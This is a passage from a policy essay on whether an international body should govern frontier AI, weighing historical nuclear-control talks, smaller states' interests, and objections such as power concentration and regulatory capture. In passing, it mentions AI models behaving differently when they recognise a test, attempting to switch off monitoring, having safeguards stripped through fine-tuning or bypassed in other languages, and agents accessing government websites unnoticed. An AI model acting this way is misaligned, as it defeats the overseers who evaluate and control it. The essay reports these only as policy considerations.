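Soviet leaders objected to inspection because foreigners would travel through a closed country and learn about its industry and military weaknesses. They would not give up the veto because the United States had more allies at the UN and could expect to win votes there. The timing also favoured the Americans, who would keep their bombs while the Soviet Union opened its territory, and would still know how to make them after giving them up.

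Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the opposite order. States would first ban atomic weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months, and work out the controls later. Like Baruch, Gromyko wanted the other side to take the larger risk first. The United States would have lost its advantage before anyone could check what the Soviet Union was doing.

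On 30 December 1946, the UN commission approved a version of the American plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan could not proceed without Soviet consent. Five days before the vote, Soviet physicists had started their first nuclear reactor, and in August 1949 the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb.

An AI agreement could fail for the same reasons. If inspections came before any relaxation of chip controls, China might see them as a way to expose its industry while the United States kept its lead. American officials might refuse to relax the controls until inspectors had shown they could catch violations. Either country could also refuse to give up its veto over penalties, as the Soviet Union did.

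Some conditions for an agreement are better than in 1946. Both countries already have advanced AI, so neither would have to forgo a technology that only its rival has. Satellites can find large data centres, whereas the United States had no comparable way to see inside the Soviet Union in 1946. When the superpowers limited their long-range missiles in 1972, both had large arsenals and could check many of the limits from space. That suggests starting with rules that each side can verify from outside, such as limits on very large data centres. Verifying such rules would reveal almost nothing about how well developers understand their models, but it could build some of the trust that closer inspection would require.

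There is one important respect in which 1946 was easier. The leading power then wanted an international authority, at least on its own terms.

### What smaller states want and what they can do

Most countries have neither a frontier developer nor a veto. Guterres noted that 111 of the countries at the first Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI. At the General Assembly in September 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017.

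Smaller states want protection from accidents that begin elsewhere. At the Bridgetown summit, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said yes when an interviewer asked whether an AI company should pay if one of its agents hacked a bank in her country. She also wanted a "kill switch" that would let her government cut off a company's models in an emergency, and said this should be a condition of sale.

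Poorer countries are badly prepared for such emergencies. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. The UN panel found that AI models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, including African languages and Caribbean creoles. A model that refuses a dangerous request in English might therefore answer it in another language, and a developer that tested only in English would not know.

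These countries also want more access to AI. Participants in Bridgetown proposed shared regional pools of AI chips, and Guterres has proposed a fund to help countries build their own capacity. These aims can conflict with slowing the development of frontier AI. Governments short of doctors or teachers may agree with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, who told the summit that in some ways AI was moving faster than safety but that it needed to spread faster, especially in poorer countries.

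A small state has little bargaining power alone. Barbados has about 280,000 people. If one in ten paid $20 a month for an AI service, the company would earn about $6.7 million a year, roughly what Anthropic took in every 52 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. A threat to stop buying would hardly matter to such a company, but carrying it out could harm the country's own banks and hospitals. A kill switch would work only for models that run on the company's servers, because a downloaded model would keep running.

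Foreigners learned how dependent they were in June, when the United States ordered Anthropic to keep two of its models from them. Their governments had no part in the decision. An international agreement could at least require notice and an explanation before a country lost access.

Smaller states can do more together. Norway and Finland launched a call for control of frontier AI models, which 32 states and the European Commission had signed by 20 November. If a group of that size required independent testing before allowing a model to be sold, developers would have a strong commercial reason to comply, as Macron assumes in his proposal for the Paris Call. A few smaller states, such as the Netherlands, also have some leverage over the chip industry.

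A majority at the UN can create a body over American objections, as the vote on the scientific panel showed. Smaller states could use such a body to collect incident reports, publish tests in many languages and set common conditions for selling AI, but not to enter a laboratory in California or Beijing. Conditions on sales would also not cover models that companies use only internally.

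## What are the arguments against creating such a body?

Some critics would oppose an international body for AI even if the United States and China agreed to it. Their objections depend on its powers, which could range from publishing reports to shutting down a data centre in any country.

### The power to stop AI anywhere

Lerner (2018), in *The Tower of Babel Revisited*, opposes global governance as a response to threats to humanity, which he says include AI. He argues that a world authority with modern technology and a "crusading faith to save Mankind" would itself be more dangerous than separate states. Citizens can vote out a bad national government or flee abroad, but they could not escape an authority that ruled everywhere.

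An authority able to stop AI development would need to do extensive monitoring. *Governance of superintelligence*, in which three OpenAI leaders suggested an IAEA for AI in 2023, concedes that stopping superintelligence would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and that even this might fail.

In Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a podcast debate with the physicist Max Tegmark, Dean Ball argued that a ban on superintelligence would also create a monopoly. Ball, who helped write America's AI Action Plan, said researchers cannot find out whether a superintelligent system is safe without building at least large parts of it, so a ban would have to exempt some approved group. He fears that group could become a "global governmental cartel". The joint laboratory that Cass-Beggs and colleagues propose would be such a group.

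Scher and colleagues concede that governments could misuse parts of their proposed agreement, such as centralised chips, monitored training and the tracking of researchers. They consider the present course worse because a private company would probably build the first superintelligence, and between one and ten people might control it. The 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* also calls for a halt. A page on its website, *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, argues that governments already ban chemical weapons and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. It adds that a ban would not intrude much on ordinary life because cutting-edge AI still needs huge numbers of specialised chips.

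That reassurance may not last. If the computing needed for a given ability keeps falling, ordinary computers will eventually be enough to build a dangerous model. Scher and colleagues think it would be wrong to monitor people's own computers, which is one reason they want to ban some research instead. But such a ban would mean watching what thousands or tens of thousands of scientists study.

Companies may also not be a greater danger than governments. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), a LessWrong post, estimates a chance of about 23 per cent that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably obeys whoever controls it. It attributes most of that risk to scenarios involving a head of government, because a company would first have to overcome its own government. These figures are largely one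 person's guesses, but the reasoning counts against an agreement run by the American and Chinese governments. However, governments that inspect each other would find it harder to seize such power in secret.

Much depends on how the body would stop a project. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines a proposed device in AI chips that could work in three ways:

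- It could let a chip's owner prove what the chip had done. The owner could refuse, and other states would then have to respond by ordinary means such as sanctions.
- It could make the chip refuse forbidden work automatically, under rules that only a large group of states could change.
- It could disable the chip unless a government kept renewing its licence.

The first version gives governments almost no new power to restrict anyone, while the third is the easiest to abuse. One safeguard would be to let any of several major states issue the licence, so that a chip would stop only if all of them refused. But the United States could then always license its own developers, so the body could not stop an American project. If every major state had to approve instead, the body could stop such a project, but any one of those states could also switch off everyone else's chips.

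The fear of concentrated power is a serious argument against a body that controls chips directly, but a weak one against a body that only inspects and reports. A body whose members impose trade penalties falls in between. States can already restrict trade, and the United States used such a power against Anthropic in June without publishing its reasons. Basing these penalties on an international body's findings could make them more consistent, but could also give a government a pretext to punish a rival.

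### Rules that favour the leading companies

Karpf (2026), a scholar who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, wrote an early rebuttal to Amodei's September proposals. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but argues that all of the proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was already winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. He also argues that the company could revise the proposals whenever they interfered with its plans.

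Karpf's most specific criticism concerns embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to bank supervisors, who are there because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Karpf thinks evaluators without such backing would be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron before its collapse in 2001. He also asks who would pay them. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators earning a fifth of that would soon apply to work at Anthropic, and paying them as much would probably require the industry's money.

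The White House Accord, signed twelve days later, did little to answer him. *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) points out that the accord names no public authority to receive the auditors' reports or impose sanctions.

Government regulators can also come to serve the industry they supervise. In 2012, a commission appointed by Japan's parliament blamed the Fukushima disaster on collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO. Companies can influence international bodies through national delegations as well. In 2017, the research group InfluenceMap found that 31 per cent of countries' delegations at a recent environmental meeting of the International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, included business interests. Their presence gave companies a chance to shape the rules, though it does not prove that they got the rules they wanted.

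The leading AI companies could benefit from such a body even if its officials were honest. If proving that a model is safe cost $20 million, a company with annual revenue of $68 billion would spend 0.03 per cent of its revenue, while one with revenue of $100 million would spend 20 per cent. Developers of open-weight models would face an even greater difficulty, because they cannot monitor or withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. A rule requiring every developer to do so would effectively ban open weights.

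A ban on downloadable models would hurt poorer countries most. Gomes, who advises a regional government in Brazil, cites research finding that only 30 countries have public cloud services offering the chips that AI needs. Most others must choose between sending their data abroad and running a downloaded model on ordinary servers. He argues that restricting downloads would make these countries more dependent on foreign companies and push some use out of regulators' sight.

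Besides AI companies, professions and businesses threatened by AI could also benefit from a regulator. Ball expects them to try to use it to block AI, for example by having it forbid models that cause job losses.

However, Karpf is mainly arguing for public authority, and an international body could supply some of what he finds missing. Governments could afford good staff. Two hundred inspectors paid $400,000 each would cost $80 million a year, about what Anthropic took in every ten hours in the third quarter of 2026. Governments could raise the money through a levy on large developers. They still could not match the tens of millions of dollars that rival companies offer top engineers, so a few of the people best able to judge a model would be too expensive to hire.

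Rules could also spare small developers by exempting less capable models. But safety and commercial advantage are sometimes hard to separate. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers removed the safeguards from a closed OpenAI model for less than $0.20, using the company's own customisation service. That weakens the case for regulating only open models. OpenAI can still shut down a customer's account, though, whereas nobody can recall a downloaded model. A stricter rule for open weights might therefore be right even if the leading companies lobbied for it to protect their profits.

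Regulatory capture is a risk for any body that sets standards, even one that cannot impose penalties. Capture does more damage when the standards are binding, because governments can ignore bad advice but not a bad licensing decision. National regulators are just as vulnerable, so the risk is a reason to design an international body carefully, not to prefer national ones.

### Paperwork, and useful systems that nobody can explain

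A legal duty to understand AI systems could be too easy or too hard to meet. If regulators accepted a well-written report as proof, companies would produce reports without necessarily understanding their systems, much as the engineers of the Nimrod aircraft produced a safety case without finding the danger. Insisting on a real explanation, however, might block systems that work well and do little harm.

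Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, illustrates the second danger. The Australian psychiatrist John Cade reported in 1949 that it calmed manic patients, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it for mania in 1970. According to its American label, how it stabilises mood is still unknown, so if the FDA had required an explanation first, patients would still not have the drug. Doctors can use it because trials have shown its effects and regular blood tests let them monitor it. The tests are needed because a helpful concentration in the blood is close to a poisonous one.

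Ball similarly argues that standards should come after experience with a technology. Americans have usually built a technology, learned from using it and dealt with harms in court before writing standards. He thinks that regulators who start with the standards tend to make them "unrealistic and burdensome". He notes that even aviation regulators set detailed standards for parts, such as engine blades, rather than asking a manufacturer to prove that an aircraft will never crash. General-purpose AI has no comparable list of parts, and a regulator covering all its uses would need very broad authority.

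Tegmark replied that the example of medicine supports regulating AI in advance. A drug company must use trial data to show independent experts that its product's benefits outweigh its harms, but the regulator does not tell it which ingredients to use. An AI developer could likewise be required to show that its model would not help terrorists make biological weapons and would stay under control. He argued that learning from accidents worked for cars but does not work for a technology where one mistake is too many.

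This is a good argument for licensing, but not for a duty to explain how AI systems work. The FDA requires evidence that a drug is safe and effective, and it approved lithium on that basis even though scientists didn't understand how the drug worked.

Trials are less informative for AI than for drugs, though. Lithium acts the same way whether or not a patient is in a trial, whereas an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. Lithium has also stayed the same for decades, while developers replace their leading models within months.

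An explanation can also reveal mistakes that tests miss. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool made by the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant that the doctor already suspected an infection. Anyone who knew how the tool made its predictions could have spotted the problem before a hospital used it. A proper trial in hospitals would also have revealed the failure, though not necessarily its cause.

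How much explanation a regulator should require depends on how much harm a failure could cause. Suppose a medical model would save 2,000 lives a year, and a regulator holds it back for a year until its developer can explain an odd behaviour. If the worst plausible failure would kill 50,000 people, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of that failure by more than four percentage points. If the model could help cause a pandemic that killed 50 million, any reduction of more than 0.004 percentage points would be enough.

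The comparison with medicine is therefore a strong argument against making understanding a legal requirement for every AI system. It does not rule out a narrower duty to explain specific warning signs in the most powerful models, such as an attempt to switch off monitoring. Under that duty, an inspector would still have to judge whether the explanation was true, and companies would learn what kind of explanation inspectors liked. These objections do not apply to an international body that licenses models on evidence of risk, or to one that only collects such evidence.

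### Resilience and national institutions

Some researchers would rather prepare society for dangerous AI than rely on preventing it. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace that depends more on people and organisations than on what the technology can do. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want many kinds of defence, and call resilience the most neglected. They criticise both technology executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and critics of the industry who rely mainly on slowing AI down.

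Resilience means that an attack or accident does less harm, whoever caused it. For example, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences. Ball supports this measure, which works regardless of which model designed the sequence. A hospital can keep paper records and practise working without its computers.

There is plenty of such work to do. In *Load-Bearing*, Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn that American operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can guard against its risks. An international warning system would have been little help in a case Görgen describes. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission earlier that year. The company had not noticed at the time, so it could not have warned anyone, and the agencies had only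 their own defences to rely on.

The case for national institutions is partly practical. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that a durable global system is doubtful while international institutions are weakening, and that the United States should concentrate on rules at home. A country with working rules would be best placed to use any brief opportunity for international cooperation. Lerner adds that voters can hold a national government responsible more easily than a global one.

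The best reply is that some dangers may be too hard to defend against. Scher and colleagues give the example of biological weapons, which could be cheaper to use than to stop. Even where defenders would eventually win, as they might in computer security, attackers could have the new tools first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts, who still saw more than a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous AI capabilities, and from weapons and cyberattacks, after practical measures to reduce the risk. These estimates are judgements, but they suggest many experts do not expect ordinary precautions to be enough.

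Resilience and international oversight can also support each other. A buyer who is refused dangerous DNA in one country can try a supplier in another, so screening works better under common rules. Shared incident reports would help hospitals and banks prepare for new kinds of attack. The argument for resilience is therefore a weak objection to a small body that shares information, though it is a reason not to put most of the available money and talent into an international body, especially one based on a treaty with penalties that might take a decade to negotiate.

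Whether national regulators could replace an international one depends on which mistakes do more harm. If five countries' regulators worked independently and each had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly blocking a useful model, all five would block it only once in 100,000 cases. People somewhere would almost always get to use it, and others could learn from them. But if each regulator also had a 10 per cent chance of wrongly approving a dangerous model, the chance that at least one would approve it is 41 per cent. A single world regulator with the same error rates would make each mistake 10 per cent of the time. Separate regulators are therefore better for a model whose failures would stay within one country, but a bad choice for one that could start a pandemic.
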